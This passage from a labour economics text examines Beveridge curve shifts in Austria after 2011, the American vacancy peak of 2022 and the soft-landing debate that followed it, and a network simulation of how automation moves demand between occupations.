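Christl measured mismatch directly by dividing job seekers and vacancies among the five types of task and 85 local districts and adding up the gaps between their shares, which gives twice the movers index. This measure rose slightly in 2011 and 2012, fell until 2014 and then climbed to its highest level since 2004. Mismatch across districts and types of task therefore got worse. But a large number of newcomers looking for work in a few places and occupations would widen the same gaps.

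### The opening of May 2011

Eight central and eastern European countries joined the European Union in 2004, and Romania and Bulgaria joined in 2007. Austria restricted access to its labour market for the longest transition period allowed, so workers from the first group gained free access only in May 2011 and those from the second only in January 2014. Schmieder and Weber (2018), in *How did EU Eastern enlargement affect migrant labor supply in Austria?*, found that the number of employees from the eastern member states, including Croatia, rose from about 62,000 in 2003 to 247,000 in 2016, or 8 per cent of employment. Growth accelerated after each opening.

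Evidence from Hungary confirms that many workers left. Lindner, Reizer and Weber (2023) estimate in *The labor market effects of worker outflow* that the opening reduced employment in the Hungarian border region by 5 per cent and raised wages there by 1 per cent.

Schiman had to separate the effect of these arrivals from everything else that was happening. He took Blanchard and Diamond's approach, with monthly figures for employment, unemployment and vacancies, but told the three kinds of shock apart only by the direction in which they first move each figure:

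| Shock | Employment | Unemployment | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger demand | Up | Down | Up |
| More reallocation or worse matching | Down | Up | Up |
| More labour supply | Up | Up | Either way |

New workers make it easier for firms to fill jobs, so employment rises, but some don't find work at once, so unemployment rises too. Vacancies may fall because firms fill them faster, or rise because hiring has become cheaper. Schiman used data from 1988 to 2017 to collect 5,000 versions of the model that satisfy these conditions, and focused on those near the middle of the range.

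He then calculated how the curve would have moved from May 2011 if only one kind of shock had occurred. Supply shocks alone reproduce most of its path. Unemployment rose first, then vacancies, and finally unemployment began to fall while vacancies kept rising. In a demand shock, vacancies would have moved first. Employment also grew throughout, which neither weak demand nor worse matching would produce by itself.

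Schiman separated Austrian from foreign workers and found that the supply shocks that moved the curve came from foreign workers. These shocks were strongest in the east. In the three western states, which border none of the new EU member countries, supply shocks hardly affected the curve, and he attributes the rise in vacancies there to reallocation.

He attributes "the bulk" of the shift to labour supply but gives no percentage, and his method would make any percentage hard to defend. In the version of his model nearest the middle of the range, a noticeable part of the shift came from fixed terms, which represent no economic event. He therefore chose a version almost as close to the middle in which these terms mattered least. In that version, supply shocks still fitted the curve's path best, but reallocation shocks explained more of how far it moved. He also used a larger model that includes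 output, prices and wages to separate matching from other causes, and found that changes in matching efficiency had not moved the curve in recent years.

Christl objects that Schiman's model uses one set of average relations for three decades. Such a model could miss a change in matching that came only after 2014. Christl's own method, however, misses people who have just arrived from abroad. He followed the same people in the Austrian labour force survey from one quarter to the next, so someone who was living in Hungary in the first quarter is not in the sample. His measure of labour supply mainly reflects residents who start or stop looking for work. Resident labour supply was changing too, since growing numbers of women and older people were joining the labour force, as Eppel, Bock-Schappelwein and colleagues (2018) report in *Der österreichische Arbeitsmarkt seit der Wirtschaftskrise*.

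### Who competed for which jobs

If newcomers had taken routine manual jobs from people already in Austria, supply alone might account for Böheim and Christl's result. The newcomers certainly did manual work. In the three years after May 2011, 78 per cent of employees from the first eight countries had blue-collar jobs, compared with 35 per cent of Austrians. But the industries do not fit well:

| Industry | Workers from the eight countries | Austrian workers |
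|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 13.9% | 19.6% |
| Construction | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 21.4% | 4.3% |
| Services other than trade, transport, hotels and restaurants | 28.7% | 47.2% |

Many newcomers worked in hospitality or construction, where much of the work is manual but not routine. The Beveridge curve for non-routine manual work barely moved. The overlap was probably greatest in the last row, because about a quarter of the newcomers there worked for temporary employment agencies or cleaning firms.

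Schiman's estimates do imply some competition between foreign workers and Austrians for jobs. Six months after a foreign supply shock, for every 100 people it has added to the labour force, about 100 more foreigners have jobs, 50 fewer Austrians do, and 50 more people are unemployed. After ten years, employment among Austrians has returned to its initial level, but about 30 more people are still unemployed for every 100 added.

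Technology does not easily explain when the Beveridge curve moved. Bock-Schappelwein, Famira-Mühlberger and Leoni (2017), in *Arbeitsmarktchancen durch Digitalisierung*, a WIFO study of digital technology and jobs, found that manufacturers cut manual jobs, routine and non-routine combined, by 37 per cent between 1995 and 2015. This was about 10,000 jobs a year, some of them lost because firms moved production abroad. Yet the curve was stable for nearly all of those 20 years. The steady loss of factory work could explain the later shift only if something else had until then helped the people who lost their jobs.

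Until 2011, laid-off factory workers may have moved into routine manual jobs in services, which grew by 6 per cent over the same period, to 267,500. After that, they would have faced more competition for these jobs from workers from abroad. This would explain why both developments were needed, but it is a conjecture, because none of these studies followed laid-off workers to their next jobs.

### Why both can be right

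The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because Schiman identifies a shock by how it starts, while Böheim and Christl measure how well hiring works afterwards. If newcomers have different skills from those employers are advertising for, or look for work in places with few vacancies, the increase in labour supply will itself reduce matching efficiency. Employment and unemployment still rise together, so Schiman's model attributes the whole effect to a supply shock.

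Schiman's own figures suggest that something like this happened. He estimates that by the end of 2017 foreign supply shocks had raised employment by 2.2 per cent, unemployment by 20 per cent and vacancies by almost 40 per cent. In a labour force of 100 with 5 unemployed, one of the 5 would find work each quarter at roughly the Austrian rate. The shocks he estimates would add about 0.12 people a quarter to this labour force. With 6 unemployed and 40 per cent more vacancies, the square-root matching formula gives 1.3 hires a quarter. But only about 1.14 hires are needed to replace separations, absorb the arrivals and let unemployment fall as slowly as it does in his estimates. Matching efficiency must therefore have been about 12 per cent lower, because otherwise unemployment would have dropped below its old level.

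Part of that loss could be only apparent, because commuters compete for Austrian vacancies but need not be counted among Austria's unemployed. Schmieder and Weber cite research on workers from the eight countries who took their first Austrian job in the year after the opening. In Burgenland, on the Hungarian border, 91 per cent of them commuted from abroad, and in Vienna 38 per cent did. If one such commuter is always looking for work in the economy of 100, with the usual five vacancies, unemployment settles at 5.8 instead of 5. An economist who did not know about her would calculate that matching efficiency had fallen by 8 per cent. But this effect should be clearest in Burgenland, and Böheim and Christl found that matching there was stable. Commuters are therefore unlikely to explain much of the national loss.

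Christl attributes the rise in unemployment after 2011 to labour supply and more frequent separations, which together added more than a percentage point, and the rise after 2014 almost entirely to less efficient matching. He estimates that unemployment in 2016 would have been 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points lower if matching had not changed. This is far less than the 2 points that he and Böheim found using registered unemployment, so the size of the matching loss is still uncertain. The sequence is plausible, but Romanians and Bulgarians gained free access to the Austrian labour market in January 2014, so the timing does not cleanly separate the effect of matching from that of labour supply.

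Böheim and Christl expect the effect of a supply shock to fade and a loss of matching efficiency to last. Schiman estimates that the extra unemployment from such a shock peaks after about five years, as firms gradually create jobs for the larger workforce. Unemployment fell in 2017 and 2018. The inflow of foreign workers had hardly slowed by mid-2017, when Schmieder and Weber's data end, so the fall did not depend on an end to the inflow. *Anstieg und Verfestigung der Arbeitslosigkeit seit der Wirtschaftskrise* (Eppel, Famira-Mühlberger and colleagues, 2018) describes a labour market that was recovering but still affected by the bad years.

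The fall in unemployment is consistent with both explanations, because a boom would also have reduced it by moving the economy up a curve that had shifted permanently. Telling them apart would require seeing whether unemployment returned to 5 per cent or stayed higher once vacancies were back at their 2014 level, but vacancies did not fall that far before the pandemic.

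## The pandemic and the vacancy peak of 2022

In March and April 2020 American employers cut more than 20 million jobs. Unemployment reached 14.7 per cent, a post-war record, while the vacancy rate barely fell. The Beveridge curve shifted far outward. Barlevy and colleagues, who trace the curve back to 1919, find shifts of similar size in the 1920s.

They explain 2020 without any change in skills. Mass layoffs raise unemployment at every level of vacancies, which pushes the curve outward and by itself would leave more vacancies open. Collapsing demand makes employers withdraw vacancies. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the vacancy rate was a poor guide to how far demand had fallen. Many of the layoffs were temporary, and employers recalled much of their old staff over the summer and autumn. By the beginning of 2021 unemployment was down to 6.3 per cent.

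The next 15 months are harder to explain. The vacancy rate rose from 4.8 per cent in December 2020 to 7.4 per cent in March 2022, its highest since the war. Unemployment fell to 3.6 per cent, which left about two vacancies for each unemployed person. Part of this was a loop around the Beveridge curve, because unemployment was falling by nearly 0.2 points a month and lagged behind vacancies. But in 2019 the vacancy rate was only about 4.5 per cent at almost the same unemployment rate.

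### The forecasts of July 2022

Core consumer prices, which leave out food and energy, were rising by 6.2 per cent a year when the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022. Higher rates would reduce vacancies, but economists disagreed about how much unemployment would rise as a result.

Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, argued that it would rise a lot. In a brief for the Peterson Institute, a Washington research organisation, they put the chance of a soft landing, meaning lower inflation without a recession, at practically zero. Their Beveridge curve was the matching function, rearranged to give unemployment:

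unemployment = hires ÷ (matching efficiency × tightness^σ)

Here σ is the exponent on vacancies, which they put between 0.3 and 0.5. They estimated that matching efficiency had fallen by 20 per cent during the pandemic, so the curve had shifted outward. They also relied on history. Summers and Domash (2022) wrote that vacancies had never "come down" substantially without a significant rise in unemployment. *Can vacancies plunge without a significant rise of unemployment?*, a post on the economics blog Money & Banking, accepted that vacancies could in theory fall this way, but judged it very unlikely given the record since 1950.

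Andrew Figura, an economist at the Federal Reserve, and Chris Waller, one of its governors, replied within the month. Figura and Waller (2022), in *What does the Beveridge curve tell us about the likelihood of a soft landing?*, started from the flows into and out of unemployment:

unemployment = separation rate ÷ (separation rate + matching efficiency × tightness^σ)

Their separation rate covers only people who go from a job into unemployment, about 1.1 per cent a month. They estimated σ at 0.3 and thought that matching efficiency had fallen by about 10 per cent. With these values, the cost of reducing vacancies depends on where the fall starts and on layoffs:

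| Fall in the vacancy rate | Change in the separation rate | Rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 to 4.6% | None | 0.66 |
| From 7 to 4.6% | Up 10% | 1.24 |
| From 7 to 4.6% | Up 25% | 2.12 |
| From 7 to 4.6% | Up 50% | 3.64 |
| From 4.6 to 2.2% | None | 1.45 |

The first and last rows differ because the curve is steep where vacancies are plentiful.

The two equations give similar results, despite the argument over which to use. Blanchard, Domash and Summers hold hires constant along the curve, while Figura and Waller hold the separation rate constant, but hires equal separations in a steady state. If σ is 0.4 and unemployment starts at 3.6 per cent, cutting the vacancy rate from 7 to 4.6 per cent raises unemployment by about 1.2 percentage points under the first equation and 1.1 under the second.

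Benigno and Eggertsson, in *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves*, trace the disagreement to the exponent σ, for which economists have no agreed value. But by Figura and Waller's figures, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.45 adds only about half a percentage point to the unemployment rate, while a 25 per cent rise in separations adds one and a half points. The more important disagreement was about layoffs. In past recessions employers had laid people off while cutting vacancies, and Blanchard, Domash and Summers expected them to do so again. Figura and Waller thought they might not, because a vacancy rate of 4.6 per cent was still high by historical standards and employers that short of staff had little reason to lay people off.

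Neither side changed its position. On 1 August, according to Central Banking's *Blanchard and Summers clash with Fed over soft landing*, the three economists dismissed a soft landing as unfeasible. In October, Fortune (2022) reported that Summers would be "very surprised" if inflation came close to 2 per cent while unemployment rose no higher than 4.4 per cent.

### Vacancies fell and layoffs did not rise

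By August 2023 the vacancy rate had fallen by a little over a fifth from its peak, a drop that had never happened outside a recession. Figura and Waller (2024), in *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us about the Likelihood of Soft Landings?*, revised their estimate of σ to 0.38 and calculated that unemployment should have risen by 0.6 percentage points, but it had risen by only 0.2. They attribute the difference to a small fall in the rate at which people went from jobs into unemployment. A 5 per cent fall in that rate would lower unemployment by about 0.3 points.

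Payden & Rygel's *US job openings and unemployment* (2024), an investment firm's note, reports that by the middle of 2024 the vacancy rate was 4.9 per cent and unemployment had risen by only half a point. With σ at 0.38, Figura and Waller's formula implies a rise of nearly a full point for a fall in vacancies of that size. Unemployment was still below Summers's 4.4 per cent, and inflation had fallen a long way, though not yet to 2 per cent. The pessimists' forecast was wrong, and unemployment had risen less than even the optimists expected.

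A similar pattern appeared in all four broad regions of the United States, and in Britain, Canada and Australia, where vacancies had also risen sharply. This makes it less likely that the American pattern arose by chance. Figura and Waller warn, however, that the latest British data suggested the curve was flattening again.

Benigno and Eggertsson also dispute the historical record. They count six American surges of inflation since 1913, and in all but the 1970s surge there was more than one vacancy per unemployed person. After the Second World War this ratio fell from 7 to 1. The vacancy rate dropped from 8.4 to 4 per cent and unemployment rose from 1.2 to 4 per cent, so the fall in vacancies accounted for more than half of the adjustment. After the Korean War and the boom of the Vietnam years, unemployment changed relatively little as the ratio returned to 1. The exception was the period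 after the First World War, when very tight monetary policy caused severe deflation.

Benigno and Eggertsson's evidence is less favourable to a soft landing than it sounds, because they stop measuring when tightness reaches 1. The recessions that began in 1953 and 1969 each took unemployment to about 6 per cent. Summers and Domash studied whole episodes, in which vacancies fell a long way and unemployment eventually rose a great deal, while Benigno and Eggertsson studied the steep stretch at the start. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the curve's steepness in a tight market is a poor guide to what happens once the market has loosened. Figura and Waller later estimated that reducing the vacancy rate by another 2.4 points from 4.6 per cent would add about 2 points to unemployment, even with no extra layoffs.

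Whether layoffs would stay low a second time depends on why they stayed low in 2022 and 2023. Figura and Waller suggest that employers who had struggled to replace staff became reluctant to let anyone go. They also suggest that the pandemic had caused a burst of reallocation, with extra layoffs in shrinking firms, and that these extra layoffs faded just as weaker demand would have increased others. The first reason could apply to any very tight labour market, but the second was probably specific to the pandemic.

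### Competition from people with jobs

Vacancies can also fall without much effect on unemployment if the Beveridge curve is moving inward. Barlevy and colleagues think this happened after the spring of 2022, because fewer employed people were looking for new jobs.

Suppose that in the economy of 100 workers, with five unemployed people and five vacancies, three employed people start looking for other jobs and employers open three more vacancies. There is still one vacancy for each person searching, so the unemployed find work at the same rate, 38 per cent a month, and unemployment stays at 5. On the old curve, unemployment would be 3.2 with eight vacancies, so the economy is now well outside it. If the three employed people then stop searching and employers withdraw the three extra vacancies, the economy moves straight down to its starting point.

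Employers open the extra vacancies to replace people who leave, and because recruiting is easier when more employed people are willing to move. Benigno and Eggertsson report that people who already have jobs fill about 40 per cent of new jobs, while the unemployed fill only about 20 per cent. In the spring of 2022 a record 3 per cent of American employees quit each month, but the rate was back to its pre-pandemic level by the autumn of 2023.

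The timing is consistent with quits raising vacancies, but people also quit more when there are more jobs to move to, so the rise in quits could be a result of high demand as well as a cause of high vacancies. Barlevy and colleagues stress that workers reconsidered their careers and work-life balance during the pandemic, which would make quits partly independent of demand, but they do not measure how much of the rise this explains.

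The rate at which unemployed people found work during the descent provides a better test. If fewer employed people were competing for jobs, unemployed people should have found work faster than the fall in vacancies implied, as in the example, where their chances did not change at all. Figura and Waller found that the job-finding rate fell by about as much as tightness predicted. Less competition from employed people therefore seems to have done little to lower unemployment after early 2022. Competition from employed people may have done more to push the curve outward in 2021, when quits were climbing.

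Barlevy and colleagues argue that different causes moved the American curve in different periods. Up to 2000, it moved mainly because of changes in the flow into unemployment, as women's jobs became more stable and the large post-war generation grew older. After 2009, the flow out of unemployment was unusually low. They cite estimates that weaker recruiting effort accounts for about 2 percentage points of unemployment in 2010 and 1 point in 2012, and mismatch for about 1 point in 2010. The two estimates for 2010 add up to the 3-point gap that Ghayad measured for April of that year. Barlevy and colleagues also list the damage done by long spells out of work as a cause, so the causes probably overlap. They attribute little to benefits, because unemployed people searched harder than ever during and after that recession.

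Studies divide up the shift in the Beveridge curve after 2020 differently. The shift was smaller than it looks on the plot. At a given unemployment rate, the vacancy rate was almost 3 points higher in March 2022 than in 2019, but the curve is so steep there that even a small outward shift leaves a large vertical gap. If the old curve passes through the averages for 2019 and σ is 0.38, it implies unemployment of about 2.8 per cent at a vacancy rate of 7.4. Actual unemployment was 0.8 points higher than that, compared with a gap of 3 points in 2010 according to Ghayad.

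### Mismatch in the United States, Britain and Japan

The pandemic looked like a textbook case for mismatch, since it emptied restaurants and hotels while people bought more goods. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Pizzinelli and Shibata (2022), in *Has COVID-19 Induced Labor Market Mismatch?*, calculated the hires-lost index for 17 American and 18 British industries. They then estimated how much higher employment would have been without mismatch, as a share of the working-age population:

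| | Before the Great Recession | Peak | End of 2019 | Pandemic peak | Third quarter of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.53 | 1.67 | 0.39 | 1.42 | 0.68 |
| Britain | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The index rose sharply in both countries and was back to its earlier level by September 2021. Employment lost to mismatch took longer to recover, because some of the people whom employers failed to hire in 2020 were still without work. Even so, the American loss in the third quarter of 2021 was only 0.3 percentage points larger than in 2019, while the employment rate was still about 2 points below its pre-pandemic level. Mismatch between industries therefore explains roughly 15 per cent of the shortfall.

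In Britain the index rose higher than ever before but led to few job losses, because the government was paying employers to keep staff on. The scheme covered up to 8.8 million people in April 2020, close to 30 per cent of employment. Because few people became unemployed, it mattered less that the vacancies were in other industries.

These results held when people on temporary layoff were left out and when people were allowed to search outside their old industry. Temporary layoffs made up about half of the rise in American unemployment in April 2020, and many of the people laid off were waiting for a recall and not searching. Pizzinelli and Shibata also sorted industries by whether staff could work from home and whether they had close contact with customers. Mismatch between these groups did not rise in Britain and was smaller than ordinary industrial mismatch in the United States. By the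 second half of 2021, the industries with the most vacancies also had the most job seekers, which by Mincer's test is a sign that people were not looking in the wrong places.

Pizzinelli and Shibata's figures stop six months before the vacancy peak. They compare industries, because the data on adverts by occupation did not go back far enough to compare the two recessions, so they would not show a shortage of cooks alongside a surplus of waiters. But the occupational adverts give some evidence against a shortage of advanced skills. Demand recovered most strongly in occupations with low pay and poor working conditions, while employment in low-skilled work was the slowest to recover. Pizzinelli and Shibata suspect that people were unwilling to return to these jobs. Employers could address that reluctance with better pay or hours, and few of the vacancies would have required retraining.

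Many people had also stopped looking for work. Pizzinelli and Shibata estimate that the unusual rise in the number of people over 55 outside the labour force accounts for about 35 per cent of the fall in the employment rate in both the United States and Britain. More of these people described themselves as retired in the United States, but not in Britain. Mothers of young children accounted for a further 16 per cent of the fall in the United States.

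Retirement explains the shortage of staff better than it explains an outward shift of the Beveridge curve. When a nurse retires, she leaves a vacancy but does not become unemployed. Her hospital then competes for the remaining job seekers, so vacancies rise, unemployment falls and the economy moves up its existing curve.

Evidence on mismatch between occupations comes from Japan, whose curve moved quite differently. Vacancies there fell quickly before the pandemic while unemployment rose only slightly, so the curve seemed to tilt inward. Di Guilmi and Rylah (2024), in *Behind the Curve*, date the break to November 2019 and find signs of change from 2018. They compared unemployed people and vacancies across five large occupational groups. The movers index was stable at around 0.27 from 2015 to early 2020, meaning that about a quarter of the unemployed were in the wrong occupational group.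 The hires-lost index never rose far above 0.05, so this mismatch prevented only about one hire in 20. Between industries, the hires-lost index doubled from 0.02 in 2017 to 0.04 in the third quarter of 2020, which is still small.

Di Guilmi and Rylah think that growing mismatch between industries, with vacancies falling most in services and retail, helped to cause the break. Alternatively, Japan may have been on the steep part of an ordinary curve. Unemployment had fallen to 2.2 per cent in 2019, the lowest for 27 years, and at that level even a large fall in vacancies should raise it only a little. A statistical test for a change in the relation between the two rates could easily detect a break when the curve only bends. Japan also has no official vacancy rate, so Di Guilmi and Rylah use openings registered with the public employment service, minus the people who found work through it.

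### Did the openings mean less?

Economists also doubted the official count of American vacancies. The Roosevelt Institute's *The US Economy Is Still on the Path to a Soft Landing* mentions a debate over whether JOLTS openings, or openings per unemployed person, still measured how tight the labour market was. One suspicion is that posting a vacancy had become so cheap that firms kept adverts online for people they did not urgently need. If so, the 7.4 per cent figure would overstate demand. Bunker's *Shifting Implications of the Beveridge Curve* makes a similar point about the years after 2009, when recruiting effort fell.

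Cheap posting does not easily explain the peak, because adverts stayed cheap after March 2022 while the vacancy rate fell by a third in little more than two years. Pay is also evidence that many of the openings were serious. Figura and Waller report that wages in adverts on the job site Indeed rose sharply during the pandemic, and that their growth peaked at the same time as tightness and slowed as vacancies fell. Firms that were only collecting CVs would have had no reason to offer higher pay.

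A smaller, lasting inflation of the vacancy count is harder to rule out. In mid-2024 vacancies and unemployment were both slightly higher than in 2019, so some of the outward shift remained. Benigno and Eggertsson estimate that matching efficiency fell 15 per cent, from 0.88 in January 2020 to 0.75 in June 2024. They suggest that spending had shifted between goods and services and that workers take longer to find a good match in a new sector, which would be mismatch. But they calculate efficiency by comparing hires with the numbers of unemployed people and vacancies, so half-hearted adverts would also lower their estimate. Data on vacancies by occupation, which JOLTS does not collect, would help to separate the two explanations.

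## A simulated wave of automation across occupations

In the cases so far, shifts in demand between occupations coincided with recessions, a war, migration or a pandemic. A simulation can impose such a shift without those other events. *Occupational mobility and automation* (Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) presents one for the United States. Its model resembles the economy of machinists and nurses, but it has 464 occupations and people can move between some of them.

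### Which vacancies people apply for

The simulation starts from an occupational mobility network, a map of occupations in which each link records how often people move from one to another. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted the moves that Americans reported in the monthly household survey between January 2010 and January 2017. If P(i, j) is the share of people leaving occupation i who went to occupation j, the links have these weights:

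A(i, j) = (1 − r) × P(i, j) for a move to another occupation

A(i, i) = r for staying in the same one

Here r is the chance that someone who changes jobs stays in her occupation, and it is 0.55 for everyone.

The simulation runs in rounds of 6.75 weeks. In each round, every unemployed person sends one application. With v for vacancies, the chance that someone from occupation i applies to occupation j is

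q(i, j) = A(i, j) × v(j) ÷ the sum over all occupations k of A(i, k) × v(k)

Suppose a machinist's links are 0.55 to machining, 0.45 to welding and zero to nursing, and employers have 10 vacancies for machinists, 40 for welders and 100 for nurses. Multiplying each link by the number of vacancies gives 5.5, 18 and 0, so the chance that she applies for a welding job is 77 per cent, for a machining job 23 per cent and for a nursing job zero.

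Each vacancy that attracts applicants goes to one of them at random. If s people apply for v vacancies in an occupation, there are on average about v × (1 − e^(−s/v)) hires. With 30 applicants and 40 vacancies, there are about 21 hires, because some vacancies attract several applicants and others none.

### How employers adjust

Each occupation has a target demand, which is the number of jobs employers want there, and an actual demand, which is employed people plus vacancies. In every round employers part with 1.6 per cent of their staff and open vacancies equal to 1.2 per cent of their staff, whatever the state of demand. They also close about 16 per cent of any gap between actual and target demand. With e employed people, the average numbers are:

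separations = 0.016 × e + 0.984 × 0.16 × (actual − target), if actual demand is too high

new vacancies = 0.012 × e + 0.988 × 0.16 × (target − actual), if actual demand is too low

The factors 0.984 and 0.988 prevent double counting. If an occupation has 950 employed people and 50 vacancies, and its target falls from 1,000 to 900, about 31 people lose their jobs in the next round, compared with about 15 if the target had stayed at 1,000.

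Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose the 1.6 per cent, the 1.2 per cent and the length of a round to fit the American Beveridge curve. They made total target demand rise and fall by 6.5 per cent in a smooth wave lasting 14.6 years, and picked the values whose simulated curve overlapped most with the actual curve from December 2007 to December 2018. This gives a separation rate of about 1 per cent a month, close to the 1.1 per cent that Figura and Waller used for people going from a job into unemployment. They had no data for the 16 per cent, but halving or doubling it changed the results little.

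The value of r is more doubtful. It comes from an estimate that 19 per cent of American workers change occupation in a year and the assumption that only unemployed people do so. But many people change occupation by moving straight from one job to another. The simulated unemployed therefore probably change occupation too readily, which would make the model understate mismatch.

### A Beveridge curve over the business cycle

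As total demand falls and recovers in the simulation, the economy moves down its Beveridge curve and back up. During the recovery, employers open vacancies faster than they fill them, so unemployment and vacancies trace the familiar anticlockwise loop, even though workers' skills and the links between occupations have not changed.

The loop's direction depends on the basic rates of job separation and new vacancies. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues lowered the separation rate and raised the vacancy rate until it was the higher of the two, the loop turned clockwise. They had picked the original rates to fit the American curve, so the good fit is weak evidence that the model is right. They also judged the fit only by the area inside the loop, ignoring dates. Simulated demand takes more than seven years to fall from peak to trough, whereas the American recession lasted from December 2007 to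 June 2009. The result shows that a business cycle can produce a loop of that size, but not that the gap after 2009 was such a loop.

To shift the Beveridge curve itself, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues replaced the observed links with equal links between all occupations. Without automation, steady-state unemployment is 5.3 per cent with the observed links and 4.1 per cent with equal ones. Limits on movement therefore raise unemployment by 1.2 points, or 29 per cent; the 2019 preprint put the increase at roughly 25 per cent. Şahin and colleagues, using a different method, found a similar 1.33 points of mismatch unemployment for 2006 in their narrower occupational groups. However, part of the 1.2 points reflects preference rather than a lack of skills, as when nurses choose not to become cashiers.

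### Two estimates of what machines can do

The first automation scenario uses Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Experts judged 70 of the occupations, and a machine-learning algorithm extended their judgements to the rest. The second uses scores by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who asked people on a crowdsourcing site to rate how suitable each work activity was for machine learning.

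Neither set of scores forecasts how many jobs will disappear. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues nevertheless treat an occupation's score, p, as the share of its working hours that machines take over. They then divide the remaining hours equally among all workers, so that the total number of jobs stays the same:

new target = labour force × e × (1 − p) ÷ the sum of e × (1 − p) over all occupations

If two occupations employ 50 people each and their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the first ends up with 10 jobs and the second with 90, and everyone works half as long as before. The change follows an S-shaped path over 30 years, and most of it happens in about 10 of those years.

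The table gives the results for Frey and Osborne's scores, as percentages of the labour force. The vacancy figures follow from the model's equations.

| | Before | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, observed links | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Unemployed for 27 weeks or more, observed links | 2.1 | 2.6 | Slightly lower than before |
| Vacancies, observed links | 2.9 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment, equal links | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
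| Unemployed for 27 weeks or more, equal links | 1.0 | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Vacancies, equal links | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Unemployment rises by 1.4 points with the observed links and by 0.6 with equal links, so limits on movement more than double the effect. If the same change takes 20 years instead of 30, unemployment rises further. Unemployment ends slightly below its starting point because occupations with low scores tend to be linked to one another, so people can move between jobs more easily once most jobs are in those occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked this by shuffling the scores at random among occupations, and unemployment no longer ended below its starting point.

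Vacancies rise with unemployment because of how the model treats total demand. Employers lose 1.6 per cent of their staff each round and automatically open vacancies for 1.2 per cent. The other 0.4 per cent has to come from closing the gap to the target, so actual demand settles about 2.5 per cent of employment below target. Total target demand equals the labour force, which gives, for every 100 people:

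vacancies = 100 − 1.0253 × employed people

Because the simulation holds total demand fixed, each additional unemployed person means about one more vacancy. Any automation that raises unemployment must therefore also raise vacancies, moving the economy away from the origin of the Beveridge diagram. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, vacancies may fall.

Total demand also matters more than the pattern of automation. If total demand fell permanently by 5 per cent, the same equation would put unemployment above 7.3 per cent, higher than the peak in the table, even if employers filled every vacancy at once. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues combined a 5 per cent fall with automation, occupations with low scores suffered considerably too.

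Total unemployment does not change noticeably when the simulation uses Brynjolfsson's scores, because most occupations have similar scores and demand hardly moves between them. By the same logic, a technology that automated 90 per cent of the hours in every occupation would cause no unemployment in this model, because everyone would keep a job and work a tenth of the hours.

### Dispatchers and pharmacy aides

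Frey and Osborne gave a probability of automation of about 0.72 both to dispatchers, who direct vehicles and crews to where customers need them, and to pharmacy aides. Their unemployment rates before the shock are also almost the same, at 3.5 and 3.6 per cent in the preprint. Averaged over the period of automation, long-term unemployment rises by 21 per cent among dispatchers and falls by 17 per cent among pharmacy aides. The difference comes from the network, because if all links were equal, any two occupations with the same probability of automation would have the same percentage change. Pharmacy aides can move fairly easily into occupations where demand is growing.

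The gap is smaller than it looks from the percentages. If long-term unemployment among dispatchers started at the national average of 2.1 per cent, it would rise to about 2.5 per cent.

Long-term unemployment also rises in some occupations with a low probability of automation, such as childcare workers and electricians (both below 0.2), because people who lose other jobs can move into them. Electricians' unemployment falls at first, as employers open more vacancies for them, and rises later when displaced workers from nearby occupations begin to apply. Dworkin (2019), in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, linked occupations by shared skills instead of observed moves and also found that the network makes automation harder on some sectors and easier on others.

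With Frey and Osborne's automation scores, limited links between occupations hurt low-paid occupations most, while almost all high-paid ones do better than they would if every occupation were linked equally to every other. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also simulated retraining, which reduced the damage. They added links between occupations that share work activities, where long-term unemployment was rising in one and falling in the other. A retraining programme that chose people only by their occupation's automation score would enrol dispatchers and pharmacy aides in equal numbers.

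### Wages, links and the size of occupations

The simulation leaves out wages. Employers in an occupation short of staff keep advertising without offering higher pay, so the model probably overstates how long vacancies last. *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition* (2026) sets wages separately in each industry and lets workers move only between industries that need similar skills. Chodorow-Reich and Wieland's evidence suggests that leaving out wages matters less in a recession, when wages respond little, than over a 30-year transition.

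The links also stay as they were in 2010–2017, and people never retire or enter the labour force, which is a large omission over 30 years. *The Structure of Occupational Mobility in France* (2024) found that entering or leaving employment accounted for about 40 per cent of moves between clusters of occupations. It also identified "condenser" occupations, which are easy to enter and hard to leave.

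More recent job moves in the United States support the idea that people get stuck in declining occupations. Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, studied occupations with high AI exposure between 2018 and 2024. In their data, 38 per cent of people leaving a declining occupation entered another declining one and about 28 per cent entered a growing one. They report that these people were 5.2 times more likely to enter a declining occupation than a growing one, but that figure is an odds ratio measured against people leaving stable occupations. The barrier is real but much lower than a factor of five suggests.

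The simulation also assumes that people can move anywhere in the country. *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (2025) removes this assumption by treating each combination of 409 occupations and 16 regions as a separate point on the network.

The preprint's table of occupations shows another weakness in the simulation. Before any automation, the simulation puts unemployment at 6.0 per cent among registered nurses, 7.2 per cent among elementary and middle school teachers and 3.6 per cent among roofers, but real nurses and teachers are rarely out of work. This is probably because the application formula counts an occupation's size twice, once in the observed moves and again in the number of vacancies, so too many people apply to large occupations. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides are both small occupations, so comparing them is safer than comparing cashiers with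 toolmakers.

Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, trained neural networks to estimate the model's basic rates from data the model had generated, and recovered the original values. Their test shows that the method could estimate the rates from good data, but it does not show whether the rates are right for the United States.

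### Generative AI on the same network

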